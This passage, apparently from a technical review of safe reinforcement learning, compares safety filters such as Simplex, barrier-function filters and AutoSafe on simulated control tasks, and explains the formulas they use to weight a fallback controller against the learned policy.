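λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

Here m is rescaled to run from 1 deep inside the safe region to 0 at its edge. The fallback's weight is 0% at m = 1 and 100% at m = 0. In between, the weight depends on p, which the agent learns. At m = 0.5, the weight is 38% for p = 1 and 8% for p = 5. The X-62A filter mixes its commands in a similar way, but with a fixed formula.

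The table gives the average return on four simulated tasks, with the number of safety violations in brackets. In the glucose task, the agent controls a patient's insulin. Each figure is a mean over five random seeds.

| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 479 (74) | −155 (24) | 0.6 (2,437) | 602 (1,896) |
| Cost budget | 475 (99) | −193 (24) | 0.0 (262,756) | 18 (17,825) |
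| Barrier-function filter | 448 (44) | −143 (13) | 132 (877) | 13 (17,502) |
| Simplex filter | 385 (0) | −124 (0) | 18 (50) | 1,881 (0.2) |
| AutoSafe | 478 (0) | −131 (0) | 741 (0) | 2,015 (0) |

The Simplex filter had far fewer violations than the cost-budget method on every task, and a higher return on three of the four. Oh and colleagues' comparison with constrained policy optimisation, another budget method, gave a similar result (see "Training with the safety layer in place: a proof and its conditions"). However, the filter started with a model of the machine and a working fallback, while the budget method had to learn what was dangerous by breaking the limits. Part of the difference therefore comes from that prior knowledge rather than from filtering itself.

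A filter's performance also depends on how it is built. The barrier-function filter would have had no violations if its barrier function had been valid, its model accurate and a correction feasible at every step. At least one of these conditions must have failed, and on the four-legged robot this filter did much worse than no safeguard. The Simplex filter allowed 50 violations on the drone despite its proven fallback. AutoSafe had no violations with the same kind of fallback, so the proof alone cannot explain its result. Intervening earlier and more gently probably helped.

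AutoSafe's results come from the researchers who designed it. On the four-legged robot, its return was 134 higher than the Simplex filter's, but the standard deviation between seeds was 758, so the difference may be due to chance. Its lead on the drone is much clearer. The experiment on a real cart-pole had only three training runs and did not test the other methods.

These comparisons rank safety layers against each other and against cost budgets. They do not rank the three classes of Tambon and colleagues, because no comparison tests a policy whose only safeguard is avoiding uncertainty, or a policy with its own stability proof. The tests by Gronauer and colleagues, which compare an ensemble-based filter with the linear safety layer and constrained policy optimisation, come closer. But that filter combines an uncertainty estimate with planning, so the tests do not show how much each contributed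 to its lower violation count.

### Combinations that repair a weakness

The Simplex design can use a stability proof to protect a learned policy that nobody can verify, because only the linear fallback has to be proved stable. Its remaining weakness is that the learned policy may act only in states from which the fallback could still recover, and a linear controller for a drone can recover from far fewer states than a skilled pilot could.

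Krasowski and colleagues suggest combining projection with a fallback controller that takes over at steps where the optimisation has no solution. This works only if the machine is still in a state the fallback can handle, so the engineer has to check for that before the optimisation fails.

Uncertainty estimates can make up for the lack of an exact model. The ensemble filter of Gronauer and colleagues does this without a guarantee. The method of Wabersich and colleagues keeps a guarantee, but someone must justify the assumed range of error.

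Cao and colleagues derive a formula that brings uncertainty into the mixture of policy and fallback. During training, the policy varies its actions at random, so the safety margin after the next action is uncertain. Let μ be its average, σ its standard deviation and M the margin that the fallback would leave. To keep the average at least β standard deviations above zero, the fallback needs a weight of

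λ = (βσ − μ)/(M − μ + βσ),

or zero if the policy already meets the condition. With μ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, β = 2 and M = 0.4, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 20%. The mixture then has an average margin of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which just satisfies the condition. If σ doubles, the weight rises to 43%.

AutoSafe doesn't use this formula when it runs. Cao and colleagues consider estimates of σ unreliable during learning, so they kept only the general principle of giving the fallback more weight as the margin shrinks. With the formula, underestimating σ would have given the policy too much control where its actions were least predictable.

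Fulton and Platzer's method addresses a different problem, that the filter's model may be wrong, by discarding candidate models that observations contradict. According to Krasowski and colleagues, its safety proof holds as long as at least one candidate is correct at all times. In the braking example, the candidates might be a dry road and a wet one. The filter would use the longer stopping distance until the car's braking ruled out the wet road. The proof would not apply on an icy road, because neither candidate describes one.
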